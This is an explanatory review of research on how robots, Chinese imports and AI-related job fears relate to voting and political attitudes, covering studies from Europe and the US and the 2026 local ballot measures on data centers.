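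The personal measure also has a weakness, because it relies on education, and people with less schooling may prefer the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the published version of the study, covers 13 countries and reports that the result holds after adjusting for nativism, cultural traditionalism, fear of losing status and globalization.

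In the 2019 study, voters exposed to automation moved away from parties of both left and right that favored open trade. Left-wing parties that opposed it did not clearly gain, even though workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution. Anelli and his coauthors suggest that the main parties had come to offer similar welfare policies, and that promises to compensate losers had become less believable, especially after the financial crisis.

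Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected weaker unions were part of the reason, since unions used to connect factory workers to parties of the left. Anelli and his coauthors later gathered union membership data for 15 countries. The share of workers in unions fell in regions with more robots, because jobs moved from unionized industries to others. This shows that robots weakened unions, but not that weaker unions changed votes.

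### Robots, imports and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots helped elect Donald Trump. Across 3,108 American counties, they compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 with the estimated increase in robots from 2011 to 2015.

Without any adjustments, each extra robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a gain of 2.0 points for Trump. Adjusting for population, industry and trade and comparing counties only within the same state reduced the figure to 0.5. Also using the local industry mix of 1980 to predict where robots would go raised it to 1.3, the paper's preferred estimate. Predictions based on European robot purchases gave 6.8 points in the most demanding comparison, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

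Frey and his coauthors used the 1.3-point estimate to calculate how three close states would have voted if robot exposure had increased less. The table shows Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton as a percentage of the vote.

| State | Actual result | 10% less exposure | 75% less exposure | 95% less exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | +0.22 | −0.20 | −2.92 | −3.75 |
| Wisconsin | +0.76 | +0.66 | −0.05 | −0.26 |
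| Pennsylvania | +0.72 | +0.64 | +0.15 | −0.01 |

If exposure to robots had been 95 percent lower, Clinton would have won all three states and the election. But Trump's lead in each was under one point, so almost anything that moved a point of the vote could have decided the result. The method compares counties with one another, so it can't show how the country would have voted with fewer robots everywhere.

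The estimate is also too large to come only from people who lost their jobs. Anelli and colleagues cite research that found each extra robot in an American area cut employment by about six workers, so one more robot per 1,000 workers would remove about 0.6 percent of jobs. Even if all those workers had switched from the Democrats to Trump, his share would have risen by only about 0.6 points, less than half of the 1.3. If the estimate is right, many of the added votes came from people who still had work, or from relatives and neighbors of people who had lost their jobs.

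Chinese imports seem to have had a similar effect. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues used the same kind of method to isolate the growth in imports that came from China's rising productivity rather than American demand. Between 2000 and 2016, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about one percentage point more in counties at the 75th percentile of import exposure than in counties at the 25th. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

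They also calculated that Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Frey and his coauthors say robots decided the same three states. Both calculations can be right, because in a very close election removing any one of several causes can change the winner.

Import competition had larger effects on Congress. Between 2002 and 2016, a more exposed district was 13 percentage points more likely than a less exposed one to replace its representative with a conservative Republican. Imports hardly changed the Republican share of the vote in these elections, but Republicans seem to have won more of the close races.

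The political response to the same economic shock also depended on who lived in a place. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most adults were non-Hispanic white. Liberal Democrats gained in the other counties, where their chance of winning rose by more than 20 percentage points. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Knowing that people will lose work is therefore not enough to predict which party will benefit.

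Imports from China surged after 2001, but Republican gains in Congress appeared only in 2010. Many candidates that year came from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement. Voters may have been unhappy for years before they had someone to vote for, though the recession of 2008 and 2009 could also explain the timing.

Autor and his coauthors call their evidence "strong though not definitive". In a study of presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, trade with China appeared to hurt Republican candidates. Autor's team argues that this result is hard to compare with theirs because the study covers an earlier period and mixes elections with and without a sitting president on the ballot.

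### Fearing a loss and suffering one

People laid off in mid-career know what they lost and who else lost it, so they might react more strongly than young people who never get hired. Autor and his coauthors suggest that trade had such strong political effects partly because its harm fell on "an identifiable set of voters" concentrated in certain places.

Older people are also more likely to vote. In a Census Bureau survey after the 2016 election, about 46 percent of American citizens aged 18 to 29 said they had voted, compared with 59 percent of those aged 30 to 44 and 67 percent of those aged 45 to 64.

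These turnout figures cover everyone in an age group, but people who lose their jobs may vote less than others their age. *Dualization and electoral realignment* reports that unemployment and insecure jobs are most common among service workers, who mostly do not vote. It attributes the growth of right-wing populism to skilled and routine manufacturing workers, who traditionally had secure jobs. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani 2022) links exposure to technological change with political apathy in 23 European countries.

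Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, makes the strongest case that fear of decline affects votes more than job loss does. He used surveys that followed the same people over several years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to compare workers who stayed in shrinking routine occupations, such as clerks and machine operators, with those who left. He found that fear of social decline increased support for conservative and right-wing populist parties, but that this support faded once people left their routine jobs. He argues that losing a job makes people care more about economic help, whereas holding on to a threatened job makes appeals to identity more attractive.

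European Social Survey responses fit this account. Among people whose jobs were at risk of automation, those who said they were coping on their present income were particularly likely to vote for the radical right.

If Kurer is right, rapid layoffs could affect populist voting less than one would expect from the number of jobs lost, because frightened workers would soon lose their jobs and some would then stop voting. But each round of layoffs would also frighten many people who still had jobs. A slow decline could keep workers afraid for decades, as it did some European farmers. Kurer studied workers during a gradual decline in routine work, so his results can't show which of these effects would be larger if jobs disappeared within a few years.

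There is little direct evidence on whether older workers react more strongly. When Anelli and colleagues left out everyone born after 1980, the estimated effect on support for nationalist parties rose slightly and the effect on voting for the radical right fell slightly, but both changes were too small to mean much. Their measure counts young people who could not get the factory jobs that someone like them would once have had, so the overall result includes them.

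Damage to careers may be greatest in the middle. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) used 18 million American résumés to estimate how much people in each occupation and area could expect to earn over their careers. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered this figure by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About a third of the loss came from fewer chances to move into better-paid occupations, which affects even people who never lose a job.

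Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. Newer workers could change direction more easily, and the most experienced were harder to replace. Trump's 2016 vote share was about 0.67 percentage points higher in areas where expected career earnings were one standard deviation lower. Petrova and her coauthors are cautious about calling this relationship causal, and they did not compare votes by experience.

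### Blaming trade and immigration

In 2016, Trump promised to bring back factory and mining jobs but, as Frey and colleagues note, barely mentioned technology. Automation may therefore have led people to vote for him even if they weren't thinking about it.

Surveys suggest that some workers blame other people for the effects of automation. In the American National Election Studies, workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration. This was true even after accounting for age, education, party, nationalist feeling, import competition and how easily their jobs could move abroad. The link is a correlation, so other differences between these workers could explain it. People can also oppose immigration without thinking that immigrants took their jobs.

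Experiments give some support to the idea of misplaced blame. In one described by Anelli and colleagues, people asked to choose which workers a company should lay off picked more immigrants when the company was cutting jobs because of automation than when it was simply restructuring.

Correcting people's beliefs about what threatens jobs may not change their politics. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three experiments by Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, who gave people evidence that automation threatened more jobs than immigration or trade did. The evidence did not reduce opposition to either immigration or trade. A short message may be too weak to change a long-held view, or the opposition may have had little to do with jobs.

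Many people recognize that machines take jobs. In a 2014 poll of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, cited by Frey and colleagues, 35 percent gave technology as a reason and 32 percent jobs moving overseas. In a 2017 survey, 58 percent of American adults wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines. Neither major party's candidate made such limits a central promise in 2016, so voters who wanted limits had no obvious way to vote for them.

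Whether people blame machines or foreign competition for job losses affects the remedy. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) point out that a better safety net would help factory workers in either case. Even so, voters and politicians argue intensely about which one to blame, and politicians who want more generous benefits often want less trade as well.

### Culture and workers with degrees

Many researchers attribute the rise of the radical right to cultural change instead of economics. On this view, some voters would dislike immigration, changing family roles or the values of educated city dwellers even if factories had kept their workers. This would explain why voters exposed to automation or import competition turned to anti-immigration parties even though left-wing parties offered more redistribution. It may also help explain why Zhang's evidence about jobs changed so few minds.

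Anelli and colleagues tested this by comparing people of the same occupational class with similar basic values and views on gay rights. The effect of robot exposure on radical-right voting fell from 2.8 to 2.1 points. The smaller figure may understate the role of economics, because hardship can make people more hostile to outsiders, and the adjustment removes that part of the effect.

Economic and cultural explanations can work together. A man may resent both immigrants and the loss of a respected job, and each feeling may strengthen the other. Stanig told Dolan that asking whether economics or culture is responsible is unproductive, and that his study identifies one cause among several. Brookings' *Does automation increase support for the far right?* suggests that public services may also weaken the link between job fears and votes, because people who can keep their homes and retrain have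 less to fear.

Most of this research concerns people without degrees, but AI could also displace lawyers, programmers and accountants. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About a third of working people thought that a robot, software or AI was likely to replace their job within five years, and the proportion was similar among those with and without degrees.

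Graduates who felt at risk were about 3 points more likely than other graduates to support populist or radical-right parties and about 2 points less likely to support left-wing parties, though the second difference could be due to chance. Among people without degrees, feeling at risk made no clear difference, which is surprising given the earlier research. Wanting more generous benefits explained only a small part of the graduates' shift. Knotz thinks authoritarian attitudes may explain more, but the survey did not ask about them.

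The survey interviewed each person once, so it can't show whether fear of replacement led graduates to the populist right or whether people who already leaned that way were more pessimistic about their jobs. It also measures fear of replacement, not job loss itself. Graduates who lose their jobs in mid-career could behave differently, as Kurer's routine workers did, and graduates normally vote at higher rates than people without degrees.

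## What studies find about AI and political attitudes

Researchers who study robots and imports can compare towns that lost jobs with towns that did not. Few people have lost work to AI so far, so studies of its political effects use measures like how much people fear losing their jobs, how exposed their occupations are to AI, or how much AI hiring there has been where they live. The results conflict, partly because these measures are so different.

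### Telling workers that their jobs are at risk

People who fear losing their jobs to machines also differ from others in education, income and temperament, so a plain survey can't isolate the effect of fear. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, addressed this by changing the expectations of randomly chosen participants. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. They asked how likely each person was to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35 percent, ranging from 41 percent among people in their mid-twenties to 32 percent among people around 50.

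The researchers then told half of the participants the average guess that people in the same occupation had given in an earlier survey. A clerk who had said 20 percent might learn that other clerks had said 60 percent, while a driver might learn that other drivers were less worried than he was. The researchers told some participants that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, but this made little difference.

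People who learned that the risk was higher than they had guessed wanted more from government. Among those who had guessed at least 50 points too low, support for redistribution rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the average income tax rate they preferred rose by 4 percentage points. They also rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. Learning that the risk was lower than they had guessed had little effect on people's policy preferences or their expectations about union membership.

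The news did not make people plan to retrain or change occupation. If the same is true of real threats, workers may not leave a shrinking occupation any faster because they expect job losses, and employers would then have to lay off more of them.

Receiving bad news also had no clear effect on an index of populist attitudes, although frightened participants were more likely to call themselves anti-elite. People who got the worst news placed themselves slightly further to the left.

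Fear of losing a job probably affects support for redistribution less than a simple comparison suggests. After adjusting for occupation, earnings and personality, Golin and Rauh found that people who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than people who saw no risk. Telling participants that their risk was 100 points higher than they expected raised the score by only 0.22. Other differences between fearful and confident people may explain much of the gap. But participants may have only partly believed the figure they were given, in which case the experiment understates the effect of a real change in expectations.

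### Compensation or restriction

Governments can compensate people who lose from a technology, by paying or insuring them, or they can restrict its use. Golin and Rauh asked mostly about taxes and benefits, so their participants had little chance to say they wanted firms to adopt the technology more slowly.

Researchers who asked about both restricting technology and compensating workers have found more demand for restriction. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, describe a Spanish experiment in which information about the risks of technology raised support for slowing it down but not for compensating workers. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, cite a study that showed workers a video of a language model doing the main task of their occupation. The videos increased support for regulating AI and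 taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution.

What people want also depends on who they think will gain from AI. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT and predicted how adopting it would affect a company's profits, prices, product quality, wages and hiring. The researchers used a statistical method to sort them into four groups by their answers.

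The largest group, 37.5 percent, expected AI to replace workers' skills and to benefit only companies. Another 33.5 percent expected it to make workers better at their jobs, 17 percent did not know, and 12 percent thought it would make little difference. People who expected replacement were more likely to want AI taxes, AI regulation and less immigration, while those who expected AI to help workers were more likely to favor education and retraining.

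In the United States, people who expected AI to replace workers were more likely to have voted for Trump than people who expected it to help workers. In Canada, they were more likely to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with ties to unions. Worry about AI therefore wasn't consistently tied to the left or the right. These votes date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so beliefs about ChatGPT can't have caused them. Party loyalty may have shaped people's beliefs about AI, or their backgrounds may have shaped both their beliefs and their votes.

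### Whether fear turns people away from politics

People who want the government to act on AI may still take no action themselves. Battiston and colleagues tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, he or she predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

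Among participants who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But participants' choice of specific policies hardly depended on which statement they had read. For example, all three raised support for redistribution by similar amounts.

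The researchers also offered participants three real Change.org petitions with the same three outlooks. About 45 percent of people who had read no statement said they would sign one, though only about 3 percent of all participants did. The optimistic statement lowered the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, but the pessimistic one had no significant effect. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which fits the results for the optimistic and balanced statements better than the result for the pessimistic one.

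The statements also moved most people toward the middle. Pessimists moved most after reading the optimistic statement, and optimists after reading the pessimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties, which look for issues that divide voters, have avoided the subject. However, among people in occupations highly exposed to AI, who are the most likely to lose work if displacement speeds up, the statements widened the gap between support for the optimistic and pessimistic petitions.

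When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy views.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) includes a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more jobs than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*, the data came from 2021, and the average view was only slightly pessimistic, at 3.16 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3.

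Granulo and colleagues tested for cause and effect in experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace more jobs than it created, and others read the reverse. The first group reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and was less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers called the effect "very large".

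Because the experiments compared a gloomy future with a hopeful one, they can't show whether the gloomy version lowered trust or the hopeful one raised it. The result on engagement seems to conflict with Battiston and colleagues' experiment, where people were less willing to sign a petition after the optimistic statement than after the pessimistic one.

One possible explanation is that Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement came with a politician's promise to protect workers. According to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, the scenarios in the other experiments concerned only whether AI would replace jobs or create them. Bad news may make people feel helpless unless it comes with a remedy they can support. Neither team tested this, and Granulo and colleagues say the psychological mechanism needs more research.

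Golin and Rauh's survey is only weak evidence that fear keeps people from voting. Intentions not to vote rose by about 5 points when the news was 100 points worse than a person had guessed, but the pattern was noisy.

### Using ChatGPT for work tasks

Reading about AI may affect people differently from using it. In July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 British adults of working age to rewrite a rude workplace email, judge two arguments about a basic income, and answer questions on a difficult text. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

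The people who used AI did not become more worried about their own jobs. About a fifth of the group that worked without it thought AI or other software was likely to replace them within five years, and the share among users was about the same. Users were 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity and 8 points less likely to want the government to limit some forms of AI.

Using ChatGPT moved people to the left. On a scale from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing), users placed themselves 0.33 points further left than people who did not use it, whose average was 4.56. Their support for government-funded training was also 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. Support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs rose less, and those increases could be due to chance.

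Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to do well themselves but worried about other people. Research on automation usually offers a different explanation, that people want more insurance when their own risk rises. Concern for others could build support for compensation even before many people lose work, but it could also fade if helping became expensive.

The shift to the left may have other causes. Participants gave their political position after answering questions about social policy, so some may have moved left on the scale to match the answers they had just given. Both groups also judged the arguments about a basic income, but only one had help from ChatGPT, whose answers could have influenced people's views.

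Everyone in the sample had a ChatGPT account, about two-thirds were men, and almost four-fifths had degrees. Few workplaces had adopted the technology at the time. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* adds that workers may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely, and that self-interest could then matter more.

### Workers in exposed occupations

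Two studies of European workers reached nearly opposite conclusions about how exposure to AI relates to political attitudes. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used European Social Survey data from 26 countries and measured exposure by comparing AI patents with the tasks in each occupation. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support the radical right. The paper attributes this to lower political trust and to people blaming migration for the effects of technology. Researchers have also proposed this explanation for the political effects of robots.

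Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that workers exposed to AI in Western Europe were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. He argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay without putting their jobs at much greater risk. People who expect to earn more have less reason to want redistribution, and Lall notes that populist-right parties increasingly favor welfare spending.

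Some of the disagreement may come from differences in timing, measurement and region. The 26-country study's surveys ran from 2016 to 2022 and ended before ChatGPT's release, so the workers can't have been reacting to it. Patents cover many kinds of AI, and the score may pick up jobs that older software was already changing. Lall's sample covers only Western Europe, where voters have different parties to choose from than voters in the east.

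The studies may also disagree because exposed workers have different prospects. Suppose three accountants have the same exposure score. One uses AI to serve more clients and earns more, another keeps her job but has stopped expecting promotion, and the third has lost his job. Lall's explanation fits the first and the 26-country study's fits the second, but neither study covers the third in much detail. The average result depends on which type is most common in the sample.

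Graduates looking for their first job may react differently. Inglese (2025) argues in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* that students tend to see good jobs as the reward for effort, so they may feel cheated if AI lowers their chances of getting one. Their politics could then change before they lose any job. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) report in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* that Inglese's evidence suggests AI has, if anything, moved young people to the left.

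### Where firms were hiring for AI

Antoniades and colleagues looked for AI's effects in American election results. They used millions of job advertisements to measure how much the share listing AI skills had grown in each occupation and county. They weighted this growth by each county's mix of occupations around 2009 and compared it with the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024.

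In counties where the measure was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic share was 3.4 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Democrats lost ground nationally in 2024, so in many of these counties their share probably just fell less. The estimate was about 5 points in areas that leaned Republican and about 2 in Democratic strongholds. The result was similar after adjusting for robots, import competition, Covid-19 and changes in local economic conditions.

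Frey and colleagues found the opposite for robots, which they linked to gains for Trump in 2016. Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons for the Democratic gains. Jobs and investment improved the local economy, and moderate voters rewarded the Democrats, who then held the presidency. Growing firms also attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic.

If voters were rewarding the president's party, the same boom under a Republican president would help Republicans. The effect would not be a lasting shift to the left, although an inflow of graduates might cause one. Telling the two explanations apart would take an election with a Republican president in office.

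The estimate also looks very large for such a small change in hiring. One standard deviation is an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of advertisements that mention AI skills, or about ten more advertisements in a county that advertises 10,000 jobs. Ten jobs can't directly move 3.4 percent of the vote, so the advertisements must be a sign of something bigger. They may reflect a wider boom that AI started, as the researchers think. Places with many graduates and technology firms may also have been becoming more Democratic anyway, and the adjustments may not fully remove that trend.

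Even if the estimate is right, it describes an early stage in which firms were hiring people to build and use AI. Antoniades and colleagues say that voters could turn against incumbents where workers can't adapt. The gains and losses may also occur in different places. If an insurer hires AI engineers in Seattle and later closes a claims office in Ohio, a study of hiring would count only the jobs gained in Seattle.

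### What a payment might not replace

Several of these studies suggest that workers who feel threatened would accept more redistribution, but money may not make up for everything a job provides. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. The Indian sample was unusually urban and educated.

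He sorted workers by what they valued most in a job. A third valued the work itself, 26 percent pay and benefits, 23 percent the company of others, and 17 percent status. The mix was similar at all income levels and in both white-collar and blue-collar jobs.

Jacobs describes the amount of money that someone would need in order to leave a job willingly:

**payment needed = lost pay + money value of everything else the job provides − money value of what life without the job provides**

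If a woman earns $50,000 a year, values her work and colleagues at $20,000 a year and would value her free time at $10,000 a year, she would need $60,000 a year to be as well off without the job. Replacing her full salary would still leave her worse off.

Most people said they would leave their jobs for less than their full pay. The typical worker who valued the work itself would have accepted a guaranteed income of 80 percent of their salary, compared with 70 percent for the typical worker who cared mostly about pay. After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, the gap between the two groups shrank to about 2 points. But one worker in five would not leave even for 120 percent of their pay. If people mean what they say, fully replacing lost earnings would satisfy most of them, but a sizable minority would still feel that they had lost something.

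Workers who cared mostly about pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. But among people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, political pessimism rose most steeply in those who valued work for other reasons, who were increasingly likely to see the political system as "rigged". Jacobs can't tell whether fear of AI made people pessimistic about politics or pessimists were more afraid of AI.

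His question is also about quitting with a guaranteed income, which differs from being laid off. Someone who loses a job at 48 has not chosen to leave and may get no such income.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because each compares different groups of people.

| Study | Who differed from whom | Political difference |
|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | Workers who got worse or better news about job risk | More support for redistribution after bad news, no clear rise in populism |
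| Battiston and colleagues | Readers of different statements about AI | More demand for government action after a pessimistic one, gone two months later |
| Granulo and colleagues | Readers told that AI replaces jobs or creates them | Less trust in democracy and less engagement after reading of replacement |
| Haslberger and colleagues | People who used ChatGPT for tasks and people who didn't | Users further to the left |
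| *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* | Workers in more and less exposed occupations | More support for the radical right in exposed jobs |
| Lall | Workers in more and less exposed occupations | More support for the mainstream right in exposed jobs |
| Antoniades and colleagues | Counties with more and less AI hiring | Higher Democratic vote where hiring grew more |

AI could help AI engineers and hurt claims clerks, and these effects could easily push votes in opposite directions. So the Democratic gains do not contradict the findings on the radical right, and neither result predicts how people would vote after large layoffs.

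Imagining a job loss also differs from going through one. In the one study that checked, the effects of reading a paragraph about AI on policy views had disappeared within two months. A layoff can lower someone's income for years, so real layoffs could have much stronger effects than the experiments suggest.

Fearing job loss and losing a job could have different political effects. Among the routine workers Kurer studied, support for right-wing populists faded once people had left the threatened jobs. If AI worked the same way, experiments that make employed people fear for their jobs would misrepresent the political attitudes of people without jobs.

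None of these studies tests what would happen if AI pushed large numbers of people out of work in mid-career within a few years. Even a big survey would find few such people today. American employers have blamed AI for roughly 214,000 job cuts since 2023. If all of those cuts became layoffs, a random sample of 10,000 people from a labor force of about 170 million would include about 13 of the people laid off. People who were never hired because of AI are even harder to find, since few of them can know the reason.

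A real test would follow the same workers, including those who stop voting, from before a layoff through at least one later election. It would compare occupations that lost jobs quickly with others that lost as many jobs slowly. It would also need enough workers aged 35 to 55 to separate their reactions from those of young people who were never hired. Researchers could begin with layoffs that had other causes, but they can't study AI layoffs this way until AI has displaced many more people.

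## How parties and voters have taken up AI and jobs

Fear of losing work to AI affects elections only if candidates or campaigns give people something to vote for, as the Tea Party may have done in places hit by Chinese imports. By late 2026, legislators around the world rarely talked about AI's effect on jobs. American voters had turned against data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, though most seem to have been more concerned about electricity bills than jobs.

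### What legislators say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches that legislators and ministers in 33 countries gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, which left 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected AI to matters such as jobs, pay, skills or control over workers. The model also recorded whether each speaker presented AI as a threat to work or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. They did not give the model the speaker's party.

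To check the model, a coder labeled 538 speeches by hand. The coder's labels matched the model's 98 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches that the researchers picked because they were hard to classify, a second coder's labels matched the model's 86 percent of the time.

AI and work came up together in only 0.35 percent of the speeches. The share roughly tripled, from about 0.2 percent in 2023 to just under 0.6 percent in early 2026, because legislators talked more about AI and more often connected it to work.

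Investment and other support for AI adoption made up 55.2 percent of the responses that speakers proposed. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a shorter working week, only 2.3 percent.

Much of the regulation that speakers wanted had little to do with job losses. A rougher breakdown by topic suggests that 36 percent of it concerned copyright and protection for artists and the media, and 27 percent concerned safeguards against displacement. Those safeguards would make up about 6 percent of all responses.

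Chueri and Törnberg suggest that compensation is rare because AI has not yet produced a large, stable group of people who have lost out and could ask for it. Similarly, American farmers won price supports only after decades of organizing.

### Where the parties stand

Parties differ most in how they describe AI. Radical-left parties described it as a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view, and mostly wanted to restrict it. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches, and mostly wanted to support its adoption.

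Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but also leaned toward adoption. Greens were more worried and split evenly between supporting AI and regulating it. Parties in government were somewhat more favorable to AI than similar parties in opposition.

Radical right parties' support for automation is surprising, because Western Europeans exposed to robots have been more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think the parties are more comfortable talking about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace rights. A machine operator who fears automation may therefore vote for a party that wants more of it. He can keep doing so as long as he votes mainly on immigration or blames immigrants for his poor job prospects. If layoffs made the conflict obvious, the party might change its position or lose his vote.

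Some experiments have found that people want to slow technology more than they want to compensate workers. In parliaments, only the radical left consistently argues for this. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that parties are out of step with voters, since studies of public opinion cover different countries and years. Parliamentary speeches also do not show what governments enact. The speeches they studied end in April 2026, before most of the American campaign.

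### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for human control of AI, organized the conference. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

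Both men were making a populist argument. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, wrote in *The rise of AI populism* (The Mining Journal, 2026) that AI had become "Exhibit A" for people who think the system works against them.

Sanders had already warned, in an October 2025 report, that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. But he and Bannon agreed more about the danger than about how to respond. Sanders wants Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology before turning to regulation at home.

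Bannon focuses on China, as radical-right parties do when they discuss AI in parliaments, but he differs from them in calling for tougher restrictions. His appearance did not commit any party to a position, because he holds no office and Sanders is an independent. Trump took the opposite view during the campaign. He said that if he were a mayor or governor, he would want a data center because "the jobs are enormous", according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

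### Voting on data centers

Voters had few ways to vote on AI itself, but dozens of towns held votes on data centers. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election site Ballotpedia, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures on November 3, 2026. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

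In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) ran a separate tracker and counted 47 measures on data centers in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Data centers lost 46 of the 47, and the side that wanted restrictions won 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes.

In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters objected more to data centers the closer they were to home. They split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. In ballot measures, the side that wanted restrictions averaged 76 percent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 percent where it did not.

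The towns that voted were not typical, because residents in some of them had already organized against a project. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents collected signatures to force a vote on four decisions to rezone land for data centers. They overturned all four by about 80 percent, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. But opposition was also broad nationally, with 76 percent of voters in CBS News's exit poll opposing a data center in their community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

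Rejecting a data center does almost nothing to protect local jobs from AI. The company can build somewhere else, and a program running in Virginia can replace a clerk in Wilmington. A vote against a data center could still be a protest about jobs.

### Electricity bills, water and jobs

The polling firm TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October about their concerns over data centers. Higher electricity bills came first, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent. Harms from AI can include much more than lost jobs, so jobs were probably the main concern of well under 15 percent.

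OpenAI, which has an interest in the results, paid for that survey, but independent polls had similar results on electricity bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026), 77 percent worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports on a July poll of 3,424 adults, in which majorities were extremely or very concerned about the effects of data centers on local electricity prices and water.

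Jobs also came up because data centers employ few people once they open. Only about two in ten adults in the July poll thought data centers were extremely or very beneficial for creating jobs, and about a third saw little or no benefit. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus group participants describe data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". People could make this complaint about what a town gets in return for its land and power without expecting AI to take anyone's job.

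Still, some voters may have opposed data centers as a protest against AI in general. Brookings argues that data centers became a way to express fears about AI taking jobs, because tech firms control the technology but need local permits for the buildings. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in the same Newsweek discussion as Buchanan that AI executives' warnings about job losses had made people more anxious. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about any one effect of AI than about a world that was "spinning faster".

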